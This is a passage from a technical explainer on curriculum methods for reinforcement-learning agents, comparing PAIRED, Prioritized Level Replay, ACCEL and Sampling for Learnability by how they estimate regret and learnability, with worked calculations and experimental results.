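3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator receives this estimate as its reward. The antagonist's training also pushes the estimate up, and the protagonist's pushes it down.

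In practice, students often developed more complex behaviour when they trained on the ordinary maze reward rather than on regret, probably because each student's regret depends on the other's erratic performance.

The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both students score 0. Among mazes that only the antagonist solves, the easiest give the generator the highest reward. A student that reaches the goal scores 1 − 0.9M/T, where M is the number of steps it took and T the number allowed. If 250 steps are allowed and the protagonist fails, the regret is 0.91 when the antagonist reaches the goal in 25 steps and 0.28 when it takes 200. The generator should therefore begin with short routes and, as the protagonist masters those, move on to longer ones.

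The estimate can be positive even when the two students are equally good, because it compares one student's best attempt with the other's average. Suppose both have solve rate p, returns are 1 or 0, and the antagonist makes two attempts. The expected estimate is then

1 − (1−p)² − p = p(1−p)

which is exactly learnability. With four attempts, the peak moves from a solve rate of 50% to about 37%. While the students are evenly matched, then, PAIRED rewards the generator for levels that both solve some of the time.

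Using a second student adds a condition to the theorem. The antagonist and the generator must together form a best response to the protagonist, as if they were one player. Otherwise there are useless equilibria. For example, suppose neither student has learned anything and the generator builds only impossible mazes. The antagonist can't gain by improving, because the mazes have no solution, and the generator can't gain by building solvable mazes, because the antagonist wouldn't solve them, so they could gain only by changing together.

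Without that coordination, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which applies PAIRED to filling in web pages, also notes that the protagonist then minimises regret relative to the antagonist, which may be far from the best possible policy. Dennis and colleagues also tried using whichever student was currently better as the antagonist, but this did worse than a fixed antagonist, perhaps because the generator no longer had a consistent partner.

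### Maze results, and a less flattering rerun

The 2020 experiments compared PAIRED with uniform sampling and with a worst-case generator, which was rewarded for lowering the student's score. Dennis and colleagues trained five students with each method and gave each student ten attempts at human-designed mazes. All three methods did well on simple layouts. On a test called Labyrinth, PAIRED students succeeded in 40% of attempts, against 10% for worst-case training and none for uniform sampling. On another called Maze, PAIRED students succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others in none. PAIRED was also the only method under which the solvable routes in training mazes kept getting longer.

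A test on a simulated hopping robot showed the problem with worst-case training more directly. The adversary applied forces to the robot's joints, and over 300 training iterations the researchers raised its strength limit from a tenth of the robot's own strength to equal strength. Once it reached full strength, the worst-case adversary made hopping impossible, and the robot's return stayed at zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary had no incentive to do this, and the robots trained against it coped better with unfamiliar masses and friction.

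A later comparison did not reproduce PAIRED's advantage over uniform sampling. Jiang and colleagues reran the maze experiment, training ten students per method and limiting every method to 25 wall blocks. After 250 million steps, the average return over eight test mazes was 0.2 for PAIRED, 0.4 for uniform sampling and 0.0 for worst-case training. According to Jiang and colleagues, the original study had limited uniform sampling to 25 blocks but let PAIRED's generator place 50. When they gave both methods 50, uniform sampling did better. The difference in limits may therefore explain some of the original gap. The original training also ran much longer, for 3 billion steps, and a generator that learns slowly might need the extra time. But the replay methods in the rerun surpassed PAIRED's 3-billion-step results well before 250 million steps.

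### Why the generator is hard to train

The generator makes dozens of decisions before it receives a single reward, and that reward doesn't show which wall made the maze instructive. Both students also keep changing, so a maze that received a high reward earlier in training may receive none now. The generator can adapt only through gradual updates to its network, whereas a replay buffer can just pick a different level.

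Small design choices can also prevent students from learning much. Dennis and colleagues tried a generator that decided what to put in each grid cell, one cell at a time. The longest routes its students learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the generator that chose locations. The researchers suspect that the untrained cell-by-cell generator produced mostly impossible mazes, from which neither the students nor the generator could learn.

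*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) documented two further failures. In mazes, the generator settled on a narrow set of designs, and in one version of the task its mazes became emptier as training went on. In a car-racing game, the protagonist fell behind and never recovered. The generator, which draws each track by choosing 12 control points, found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. After about 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler, but the gap between the students remained. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist handled easily.

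The regret in the car-racing case was real, since the antagonist's driving proved that a better return was possible. But there was no sign that the protagonist could learn to get that return by practicing more on those tracks. Regret measures the room for improvement, so it can stay high even when the student has stopped improving.

### Copying the better driver

The protagonist can learn from an antagonist that can already drive the track. Mediratta and colleagues added behaviour cloning, which penalises one student when its action probabilities differ from the other's. Either only the protagonist copies (one-way) or each student copies the other (two-way). The researchers also added an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices varied, to stop the generator from settling on a few designs.

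In car racing, two-way copying with the entropy bonus beat robust PLR on copies of real Formula One tracks, averaged over ten runs. The maze results show that the two changes contribute very differently. These are average solve rates on 12 test mazes, with five runs per method and a 25-block limit in training:

| Method | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| One-way copying | 18% |
| Entropy bonus | 45% |
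| One-way copying and entropy bonus | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

Copying alone didn't help, because the two students had similar returns in these mazes and the protagonist had little to gain from it. In a version with up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus alone did best. So much of PAIRED's poor performance in mazes came from a generator that had stopped exploring, which is more a problem with tuning than with regret as a goal. Still, the repaired method only matched a replay method that needs neither a second student nor a trained generator. The second student also doubles the amount of simulation.

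### Steering a generator that already works

Another repair, from *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), is to train the generator before the student begins, which avoids training it against moving targets. The generator is a diffusion model, which produces a level by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It learns from 10 million random mazes, and its network then stays fixed. While the student trains, a second network predicts the range of returns the student would get on a level. At each denoising step, the method nudges the unfinished level in the direction that raises predicted regret.

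The aim is to sample levels in proportion to

u(θ) · exp(ω · Regret(π, θ))

where u is the uniform distribution and ω sets the strength of the guidance. With ω at 0, this is uniform sampling. For policy B in the three-level example, setting ω to 5 gives 72% easy levels, 25% hard and 3% impossible. At 20, the shares are 13%, 87% and almost nothing. The formula comes from adding an entropy term to the regret game, which keeps the levels varied. Chung and colleagues prove that this modified game has an equilibrium when the sets of states, actions and levels are finite, but not that training finds it.

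This regret estimate needs no antagonist. It subtracts the average predicted return from the average of the highest predicted returns, so the student's own best predicted results stand in for the optimum. A level therefore scores zero if the network predicts that the student will always fail it, even if the level can be solved.

After 250 million steps, students trained this way solved 85% of attempts on 12 test mazes. The same generator without guidance reached 63%, about the same as uniform sampling, so the gain came from the regret signal. PAIRED did worse than uniform sampling. ACCEL, a replay method that makes small random edits to stored levels, reached 72%. But replay methods spend many of their episodes scoring levels rather than updating the student. When Chung and colleagues halved the steps for their own method to equalise the number of student updates, it tied with ACCEL. Its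 advantage over ACCEL is therefore that it needs fewer simulated steps, not that the student learns more from each update. The diffusion method also takes more computing time per update. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) reports 22.5 hours for 10,000 student updates, against 12.9 for ACCEL and 5.8 for uniform sampling.

### Building the maze as the student walks through it

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) went back to training a generator by reinforcement learning. The generator now fills in each part of the maze just as it comes into view of the student, which sees only a small area around itself. The generator then gets a reward for each part, based on what the student does next, instead of one reward for the whole maze. It also avoids wasting decisions on parts the student never sees.

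They pair this generator with a new estimate of regret. Suppose the student expects a return of 0.5 at the start of a maze and later reaches a position from which it expects 0.9. If the maze has no randomness and the expectations are accurate, the best policy must get at least 0.9, so the regret is at least 0.4. The practical score makes similar comparisons throughout the episode and also detects wrong turns, after which the expected return falls. Because the student's expectations may be too high, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero on any level that the student has never solved. This keeps out impossible levels, but the score again fails to distinguish them from solvable levels beyond the student's reach, a distinction that had made regret attractive.

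On ordinary 13-by-13 mazes, the method roughly matched the best replay methods and did far better than a generator that built the whole maze in advance. When Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door, it beat replay methods that used the same regret estimate, and its lead widened in mazes of 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 cells. Most random mazes with a door have another way round, so the student rarely needs the key, and needs it even less often in larger mazes. Every method received the same number of student updates in these comparisons, but the new one took about four times as long to train. It also requires a simulator in which the program can work out which settings affect what the student is about to see, which is simple in a grid but much harder in a 3D game or for a real robot.

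## How do replay-based samplers pick levels?

Replay-based samplers draw levels from an ordinary random generator, so no generator has to be trained. The teacher scores each level by how the student's attempt went, and the student keeps replaying the levels that score high. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) introduced PLR, the method that most later ones build on. PLR requires little of the simulator, which must be able to rebuild each level from an identifier, usually the random seed that produced it. The teacher doesn't need any information about what the level contains.

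PLR adapts an idea from *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015), which stored individual steps from an agent's past play and retrained the agent most often on the steps with the largest temporal-difference errors. PLR uses the same kind of error to choose a level, but then has the current student play that level again.

### A new level or a stored one

Before each episode, PLR decides whether to draw a new level or replay a stored one. When the training set is fixed, Jiang and colleagues set the probability of a replay to the fraction of levels the student has already seen. With 200 levels, the first episode is always on a new level, and once the student has seen 100, the probability of a replay is 50%. The student takes about 1,200 episodes, on average, to see all 200, and after that every episode is a replay.

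When the supply of levels is endless, the designer fixes the probability of a replay and limits the size of the buffer. Once the buffer is full, a new level replaces the stored level least likely to be replayed, but only if the new level has a higher score.

### Scoring a level by the student's surprise

After an episode of T steps, the level's score is

S = (1/T) Σₜ | Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ |

where δₖ is the temporal-difference error at step k, γ is the usual discount on later rewards, and λ (0.95 in these experiments) gives less weight to errors further ahead. If γ and λ were both 1, the intermediate value estimates in the inner sum would cancel. What remained would be the return the student actually got from step t onward, minus the return it expected at step t. The score is therefore roughly the average size of the student's mistakes in predicting its own results. PPO computes these quantities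 anyway, so the score costs almost nothing.

Jiang and colleagues expected this error to be largest at the frontier when rewards are sparse. A student correctly predicts success on levels it has mastered, and it soon learns to predict failure on levels far beyond its ability, where it fails every time. On levels at the limit of its ability, its results keep changing as it learns, so its predictions lag behind. Practising the levels with the largest errors should therefore keep the student at the frontier as it improves, without anyone having to define difficulty.

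A small calculation supports the conclusion but complicates the reason. Suppose the return is 1 or 0, the solve rate is p, and the student expects p throughout the episode. The error is 1−p when it succeeds and p when it fails, so the average is

p(1−p) + (1−p)p = 2p(1−p)

which is twice learnability. This error peaks at a solve rate of 50% even if the student isn't improving at all. A level decided by a coin toss would keep a score of 0.5 forever. Schaul and colleagues had already warned that temporal-difference errors can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy. The score can also be high on an impossible level, if the level looks familiar and the student wrongly expects to solve it, though only until the student's expectations catch up.

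### Rank, temperature and staleness

PLR converts scores to ranks before it samples. The score-based share of level i is

P_S(i) = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β)

where the highest score has rank 1. The temperature β controls how strongly the teacher favours the top ranks. Ranks keep one freak score from taking nearly all the practice.

The weighting by rank also comes from Schaul and colleagues, who explain why always replaying the item with the highest error is risky. Errors shrink slowly, so the agent keeps replaying the same few items and overfits to them. An item with a low error on its first visit may not be replayed for a very long time.

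That second problem is worse for a curriculum, because the student changes. A score describes the student that last played the level, and nothing updates it until the next visit. PLR therefore sets aside a share of practice for levels with old scores:

P_C(i) = (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

Here c is the current episode number and Cᵢ the episode in which the student last played level i. The final probability mixes the two, with a staleness weight ρ:

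P(i) = (1−ρ) · P_S(i) + ρ · P_C(i)

For four stored levels, a temperature of 1 and a staleness weight of 0.3, this gives:

| Rank by score | Share from score | Episodes since last played | Share from staleness | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0 | 0% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 24% | 10 | 10% | 19.8% |
| 3 | 16% | 20 | 20% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 12% | 70 | 70% | 29.4% |

The lowest-ranked level gets the second-largest share because its score is 70 episodes old. It may have scored low because it was too hard for the agent at the time, and only a new attempt can show whether it still is.

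The settings that worked best in practice favor the top-ranked level much more heavily. On the Procgen games, Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 and a staleness weight of 0.1. At that temperature each weight is 1/rank raised to the tenth power, so the second-ranked level has less than a thousandth of the weight of the first. The four shares become about 90%, 1%, 2% and 7%. The teacher almost always picks the top level, and the variety comes mostly from staleness and from rescoring, which moves a level down the ranking once the student learns it.

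This may explain their finding that PLR did considerably worse than uniform sampling when it used scores without staleness. At such a low temperature, a student whose levels were picked by score alone would spend most of its time on very few of them. Staleness without scores also did considerably worse than uniform sampling, which is harder to explain because both give every level about the same amount of practice.

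### The 2021 experiments

In the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues did ten runs per game, training students on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games for 25 million steps and then testing them on levels drawn from the full range. On 10 of the 16 games, PLR either learned significantly faster than uniform sampling or ended with significantly higher test returns. Averaged over all games, its final test return was 28% higher.

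Much of that average comes from BigFish, where the return nearly tripled, from 3.7 to 10.9. The average gain over the other 15 games is about 17%, and the median over all 16 is about 9%. There was no gain in Maze.

The learning-progress sampler of Matiisen and colleagues gained only 3% on average in the same test, and its score on StarPilot fell from 26.8 to 19.8. A method that alters the student's images during training, but not the choice of levels, did about as well as PLR. Combining that method with PLR gained 76%, which suggests they fix different weaknesses.

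The researchers chose PLR's settings by their test returns on these same games, which favours PLR because uniform sampling has no settings to tune. But they kept those settings for a harder version of the games, with 500 training levels and 200 million steps, and the average gain was 35%, so tuning probably didn't produce the whole effect.

They also tested whether PLR moves from easy to hard levels, using grid worlds with levels of known difficulty. In the main ones, the student has to find a key, unlock a door and fetch an object, and in harder levels boxes hide the keys and balls block the doors. PLR was not given the difficulty grades, but it shifted practice toward harder levels as training went on. With six grades, it took about 4,000 updates to find a useful curriculum. Jiang reports average test returns of 0.85 for PLR and 0.53 for uniform sampling with three grades, and 0.73 and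 0.65 with six. On a simpler task of walking through one to four rooms, PLR reached 0.81 and uniform sampling 0.80. These figures come from only three or four runs each.

On the six-grade task, PLR with 6,000 training levels also outperformed uniform sampling with access to all of the roughly 4 billion levels. The Adaptive Agents Team later used a version of PLR in XLand.

### Two stand-ins for regret

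Value error isn't regret, so the minimax guarantees don't apply to PLR in its original form. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, the study that reran PAIRED, argues that ranking levels by value error can push students toward policies with erratic results. PLR's three creators, who wrote the study with Dennis and others, propose two replacements for value error that don't need a second student.

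*Positive value loss* counts only the occasions when the student did better than it expected:

(1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 )

The estimate relies on the student's better attempts to show what is possible on the level. If the student is far from the best policy, its better attempts will also fall short, and the estimate will be too low.

*MaxMC*, short for maximum Monte Carlo, compares the student's expectations with the best return it has ever had on the level:

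(1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(sₜ) )

where R_max is that best return and V(sₜ) is the return the student expects at step t. In tasks that pay out rewards throughout the episode, the researchers use only the expectation at the start. MaxMC depends less on the current policy, because the record stands even if the student has since got worse. But it assumes that the record is close to the best possible return and that luck didn't produce it.

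The table shows how far the scores differ for the simple student from the earlier calculation, which always expects its true solve rate. The MaxMC column assumes that the student has solved a level at least once if its solve rate on that level is above zero.

| Level | Value error | Positive value loss | MaxMC | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
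| Solved 10% of the time | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Solved 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Solved 90% of the time | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here positive value loss equals learnability, and MaxMC equals regret once the student has solved the level. Before that, neither score distinguishes a hard level from an impossible one. The table also assumes accurate expectations, and in later measurements from real training, such scores mostly tracked how often the student succeeded.

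### Scoring levels without training on them

Original PLR trains the student on every level it plays, including the random ones. Jiang and colleagues model this as a game with two teachers. A curator picks the levels with the highest regret for a share q of the episodes, and a generator supplies the rest at random. They call such arrangements *dual curriculum design*. Their theorem is that an equilibrium of this game is approximately an equilibrium of the ordinary regret game, and that the approximation improves as the generator's share shrinks. For PLR with true regret as its score, the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

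2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − q)

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns.

The student maximises its average return over all its training, but the guarantee concerns its average return on the curated levels. For any policy, these two averages differ by at most (B⁺ − B⁻)(1−q), because only a share 1−q of the training is random. The policy with the highest average over all training may do worse than that average on the curated levels by up to this amount, and another policy may do better than its own average by up to the same amount, so the bound includes a factor of 2.

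If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the curator supplies 95% of the training, the worst-case regret is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the minimum. At 50% the bound is 1, which is no guarantee because regret can't exceed 1. The bound is probably loose, but random training can do real harm. Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which the extra regret gets arbitrarily close to (1−q)/2 of the range of returns, where q is the curator's share of the training. When q is 50%, that is a quarter of the range.

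The three-level example from the discussion of regret shows the same effect. Policy A did better on random levels, by 0.82 to 0.70, and policy B did better on the hard level, by 0.6 to 0.2. The curator always assigns the hard level. The student then prefers B only if

0.4q > 0.12(1−q)

which requires q to be above about 23%. With less curation than that, the student settles on A, whose worst-case regret is twice as high.

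The error disappears when q is 1. *Robust PLR* achieves this by training the student only on replayed levels. The student plays each new random level once without updating its network, and the teacher scores the level and stores it if the score is high enough. If half the episodes are replays, the student learns from only half of what it plays. The guarantee still assumes true regret, which the two stand-ins only approximate.

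### Mazes and racing tracks

Jiang and colleagues tested robust PLR in the 25-wall-block mazes where PAIRED had done badly, and in a car-racing game. The racing student saw only an overhead image of its surroundings. It trained on random tracks and then drove on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which are too intricate for the training generator to produce. The table gives average returns over ten runs per method.

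| Method | Eight test mazes | 20 Formula One tracks |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| PAIRED's generator with replay | 0.4 | 293 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.4 | 341 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

PLR and robust PLR used the same score within each task (MaxMC in the mazes, positive value loss on the tracks), so their results differ because only PLR trained the student on random levels. On the tracks, robust PLR did much better, and the difference is statistically clear, even though it made half as many updates. Robust PLR also beat a published racing agent that had a more complex network and far more training. That agent averaged 477, but in a single training run.

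The evidence is weaker in the mazes. After 250 million steps, the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 is about the size of the standard errors. Robust PLR reached 0.7 after 500 million steps, when it had made as many updates as PLR had after 250 million, and the researchers report that this difference is significant. The first comparison matters more to someone who can run only a limited number of simulated steps.

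Replay's advantage over uniform sampling nearly disappeared when generators could place up to 50 blocks. Random mazes were then complex enough that agents trained with uniform sampling or any of the replay methods solved most of the test mazes by 500 million steps.

Replay can work quite differently depending on its settings. For racing, the staleness weight was 0.7, so most replays went to the stored tracks that had gone longest without being replayed. Much of the selection must have happened when the teacher selected which tracks to keep, and less when it picked among them for replay.

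### ACCEL: editing the levels worth keeping

Replay can only select from what the generator happens to produce. In a large design space, a random draw may almost never give a level that suits an advanced student. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, address this by building new levels out of good old ones. Their method is called ACCEL, for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. In the maze experiments it worked like this:

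1. The generator produces empty rooms, and the teacher stores some of them with their scores.
2. In 20% of rounds, the student plays a fresh level from the generator. The teacher scores it by positive value loss, and the student doesn't train on it.
3. In the other 80%, the student replays a stored level and trains on it.
4. The teacher then makes five random edits to the replayed level, each of which adds a wall, removes a wall or moves the goal.
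5. The student plays the edited level without training, and the teacher stores it if its score is high enough.

The teacher edits levels at random, but complexity builds up because it discards edited levels with low scores and edits the others again. In one series of edits to a maze, students from every stage of training could solve the 27th generation, but only students from the second half of training got high returns on the 63rd.

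The method relies on small edits usually changing regret only a little. This doesn't always hold in a maze, where one added wall can seal off the goal. But a sealed maze soon scores near zero and drops out, so the method only needs a fair share of edits to keep the level useful.

ACCEL also spends more of its simulation on scoring than robust PLR does. In ten rounds, the student plays an average of eight replays, eight edited levels and two fresh ones, but trains only on the replays. It therefore trains on 44% of episodes, compared with 50% for robust PLR at its usual setting. The researchers compare methods after equal numbers of student updates. In the mazes, 20,000 updates took 369 million steps with ACCEL and 327 million with robust PLR. Uniform sampling trains on every episode, so it would need only about 164 million.

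### What editing adds to selection

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL with a simple start and with the same random generator as the other methods, which separates the effect of editing from that of starting simple. The table gives average solve rates on 12 test mazes (five runs) and average returns on six courses for a two-legged walker (ten runs). The generator for the walker's courses uses eight parameters to control stumps, stairs, gaps and rough ground.

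| Method | Mazes | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 62% | 61 |
| Robust PLR | 71% | 103 |
| ACCEL, random start | 88% | 141 |
| ACCEL, simple start | 90% | 203 |

In the mazes, nearly all of ACCEL's improvement over robust PLR comes from editing. For the walker, the simple start adds 62 points and editing adds 38. Walkers that begin on difficult terrain may learn to stand still, because the penalty for falling is 100 points. But the researchers did not try a simple start with robust PLR or uniform sampling, so the table doesn't show how much of the walker's gain the simple start would have produced without editing.

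The researchers also tested whether editing helps merely because the student sees more levels. They replaced each edited maze with a new random one and trained for 10,000 updates. The average solve rate was 58%, compared with 79% with editing and 69% for Robust PLR, so the extra levels did not explain the gain. They also used reinforcement learning to train an editor to raise each level's score. The solve rate with this editor was 74%, no better than with random edits.

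ACCEL's students also sometimes solved mazes much larger than those they had trained on. In random mazes of 51 by 51 cells, they succeeded in 53% of attempts, compared with 25% for robust PLR, while the other methods failed. At 101 by 101, success fell to 8% for ACCEL and 4% for robust PLR.

On the standard hard course for the walker, which mixes several obstacles, ACCEL reached an average return of 236. A student trained directly on that course for a billion steps reached 239. ACCEL matched this without targeting that course in training, though it used about twice as many steps. ALP-GMM, which had worked well with two parameters, averaged only 79 over the six courses in this larger space.

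A version with five parameters allowed a comparison with *POET*, an earlier method that evolves a population of courses together with a specialist walker for each. ACCEL produced courses that met all three of POET's thresholds for extreme difficulty, which cover stump height, gap width and ground roughness, and it used under 0.5% of POET's simulated steps. On a fresh set of such courses, ACCEL's students succeeded only 12% of the time, though this was higher than the 2% for ALP-GMM and 1% for robust PLR. They rarely solved courses built to the specifications of six of POET's hardest. Each POET specialist had to solve only one fixed course, whereas ACCEL trains a single student for all of them.

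Editing can also fill the buffer with levels descended from the same few originals. In a small grid with lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a buffer of 4,000 levels and no fresh random levels with a buffer of 10,000 and 10% fresh levels. In the smaller buffer, a much larger share of the top-scoring levels descended from ten originals, and students trained on it did clearly worse in tests. The researchers doubt that adjusting such settings will be enough in more open-ended task spaces.

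## Do the scores find the frontier?

In *No Regrets*, Alexander Rutherford, Michael Beukman and colleagues tested the scores used by PLR and ACCEL on a student in real training and found that they didn't identify the frontier. The scores would identify it if the student always knew its own chances of success, because positive value loss would then equal learnability, and MaxMC would equal regret on any level the student had ever solved.

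The researchers used JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot has to reach a goal without hitting the walls. The robot receives its own speed and the direction of the goal, but detects walls only through a laser scanner with a range of six metres. The researchers ran the best student that PLR had trained with MaxMC on random levels until they had collected 2,500, spread evenly over ten bands of solve rate. They then ran the student on these levels again and plotted each level's score against its solve rate.

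MaxMC did not correlate with learnability. It rose slightly with the solve rate, when it should have fallen as regret does. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many mastered levels scored as high as levels at the frontier.

The replay buffers show what this does to a curriculum. These are averages over training, from three runs per method:

| Levels | Mean solve rate | Mean learnability |
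|---|---|---|
| In PLR's buffer | 84–85% | 0.01–0.02 |
| In ACCEL's buffer | 94–97% | 0.01 |
| Drawn at random | 69% | 0.01 |
| Chosen by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

Learnability can't exceed 0.25. Levels chosen for it were close to that maximum, while those in the PLR and ACCEL buffers were close to zero. Even the 50 highest-scoring levels in those buffers had low learnability. The buffers were hardly better than random draws on this measure, though the random levels were scored on a different student. The buffers' higher solve rates suggest that the regret estimates removed impossible levels, but the estimates failed to remove mastered ones.

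### What happens when the student misjudges its chances

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the student's value estimates are the cause. A robot that sees only six metres can't tell an easy maze from a hard one that looks the same from the start, so it can't predict its return accurately in either.

An extreme case shows why this would favour mastered levels. Suppose returns are 1 or 0 and the student can't distinguish between levels, so it predicts a return of 0.7 on all of them. Each success then exceeds the prediction by 0.3. Positive value loss ignores failures, so on a level with solve rate p it averages 0.3p, which is highest on levels the student always solves. MaxMC is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 on every level the student has solved at least once, regardless of solve rate.

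| Level | Positive value loss, accurate student | Positive value loss, student expecting 0.7 | MaxMC, accurate student | MaxMC, student expecting 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Solved 10% of the time | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Solved 50% of the time | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Solved 90% of the time | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Always solved | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.3 |

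A real student revises its expectations as it explores, so its scores should fall between the two cases. Both scores still filter out levels that the student never solves, which is consistent with the contents of the buffers.

### Measuring the solve rate directly

A teacher can avoid value estimates by having the student attempt each level several times and counting successes. It can then choose levels of middling difficulty, an idea that predates this dispute. *No Regrets* credits the idea to Carlos Florensa and colleagues, who proposed training on "goals of intermediate difficulty" in 2018, and takes the formula p(1−p) from Tzannetos and colleagues.

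One argument for the formula p(1−p) treats it as expected improvement. The student has a success to learn from with probability p, and its solve rate can rise by at most 1−p. The product is a rule of thumb, since one success doesn't normally take a student all the way to mastery.

Tzannetos and colleagues gave it a firmer basis by proving that, for two very simple kinds of learner, practising the task with the highest p(1−p) brings the largest expected gain at each step. A learner with one adjustable number x shows how such a result can arise. Let its solve rate be

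p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The slope of this curve is p(1−p). Policy-gradient training moves x in proportion to the slope, so with step size η, x rises by ηp(1−p) on average. The solve rate rises by that amount times the slope again, or about

ηp²(1−p)²

This is also largest at a solve rate of 50%, so learnability ranks the tasks correctly, but it understates the differences between them. For this learner, a task solved half the time produces about 28 times as much progress as one solved 5% of the time, but its learnability is only five times as high. The calculation also assumes that practice on one task doesn't affect the others.

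Learnability is also the variance of the student's result on a level. If X is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then X² = X, so X and X² both have mean p, and the variance is p − p² = p(1−p). A high score therefore means the student's results on the level are inconsistent.

The drawback is the number of attempts required. A student with a 5% solve rate has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row, which makes the level look impossible. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes 59 attempts, or 295,000 episodes for 5,000 levels. Levels in the middle are much easier to recognise, since ten attempts at a level solved half the time have only a 1 in 512 chance of being all successes or all failures. A teacher that selects only the levels nearest 50% can therefore use few attempts per level, but it will often miss skills that are just emerging.

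### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues built a curriculum on this score and called it Sampling for Learnability (SFL). In JaxNav with one robot, it works like this:

1. The generator produces 5,000 random levels.
2. The current student plays each of them for 2,000 steps without learning, starting again whenever an attempt ends.
3. The teacher computes p(1−p) for every level and keeps the 100 highest.
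4. For the next 50 updates, the student trains on levels drawn at random from those 100.
5. The teacher throws the 100 away and goes back to the first step.

SFL needs no staleness weight because no score is more than 50 updates old. The best settings varied by domain. In Minigrid, the standard maze environment, the teacher scored 25,000 levels, kept 1,000, and used fresh random levels for half of training.

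Each round in JaxNav uses 10 million steps for scoring and about 6.6 million for training. In Minigrid, scoring uses more than seven times as many steps as training. Yet a JaxNav run with one robot took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR and 84 for robust PLR. Scoring is fast because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor, and because scoring skips the slow work of updating the network. In Minigrid, scoring took 2.2 seconds for every 35 seconds of training.

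### Testing on each student's worst levels

Most earlier studies tested students on a handful of mazes designed by hand. Rutherford and colleagues object that such mazes are arbitrary, and that they don't test the main promise of regret-based methods, which is good performance in the worst solvable cases. They propose measuring conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance for the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. Here the outcome is success on a level:

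1. Draw 10,000 random levels that have a solution.
2. Have the trained student attempt each one ten times, and pick out the worst α per cent.
3. Have it attempt those levels again, and report the average success rate on the new attempts.

The repeat is there because the student does badly on some levels by chance. If its true solve rate were 90% on all 10,000 levels, it would still succeed six times or fewer on about 128 of them. The worst 1% would then appear to have a solve rate of 60% or less. With α at 100%, the measure is the average success rate.

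In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar average success rates, and most students solved the vast majority of levels. But on the worst α% of levels, students trained with SFL did better than those trained with uniform sampling, PLR or ACCEL, over a wide range of α.

SFL chose levels with slightly longer routes and slightly fewer walls than PLR's. The main difference was that SFL's levels involved tight turns around obstacles, which wall counts don't measure.

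When four robots share a map, SFL adds up the learnability of each robot's task. Here the regret-based methods failed to beat uniform sampling, and SFL beat them all, on both random and hand-designed maps. But the researchers gave every method the same number of updates, not the same amount of time. On one machine, a run took 25 hours with SFL and 18 with ACCEL.

In Minigrid, most methods did about equally well on the usual hand-designed mazes, but SFL was clearly better on the worst random ones. This advantage disappeared when the researchers halved the maximum number of walls. In JaxNav, however, SFL stayed ahead even on maps with fewer obstacles.

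The last domain was XLand-Minigrid, a grid world related to XLand whose tasks combine a goal with rules about what objects do. SFL beat PLR and uniform sampling there at equal computing time, both on the worst tasks and in average return. The evidence comes from ten runs per method in Minigrid and single-robot JaxNav, and five in the other two domains.

Tuning doesn't seem to explain the results. In JaxNav, the researchers used fewer tuning runs for SFL (60) than for PLR (90) or ACCEL (270), and they had tuned the underlying learning algorithm for uniform sampling. The score itself made a difference, since PLR and ACCEL improved when learnability replaced MaxMC, and SFL got worse when it used positive value loss. SFL with learnability remained the best combination.

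### A bad target or bad estimates

These results could mean that regret is a poor guide to what a student should practise, or that it is a good guide but MaxMC and positive value loss measure it badly.

To test whether the problem was regret itself or the estimates of it, Rutherford and colleagues ran SFL with a different score in single-robot JaxNav. They restricted the teacher to solvable levels and had it pick those with the highest 1−p, where p is the agent's solve rate. The best possible solve rate on a solvable level is 100%, so 1−p is close to the true regret. This "oracle" was the only method that matched standard SFL on both the worst random levels and the hand-designed ones. Regret was therefore a good target in this domain, but the estimates of it were poor.

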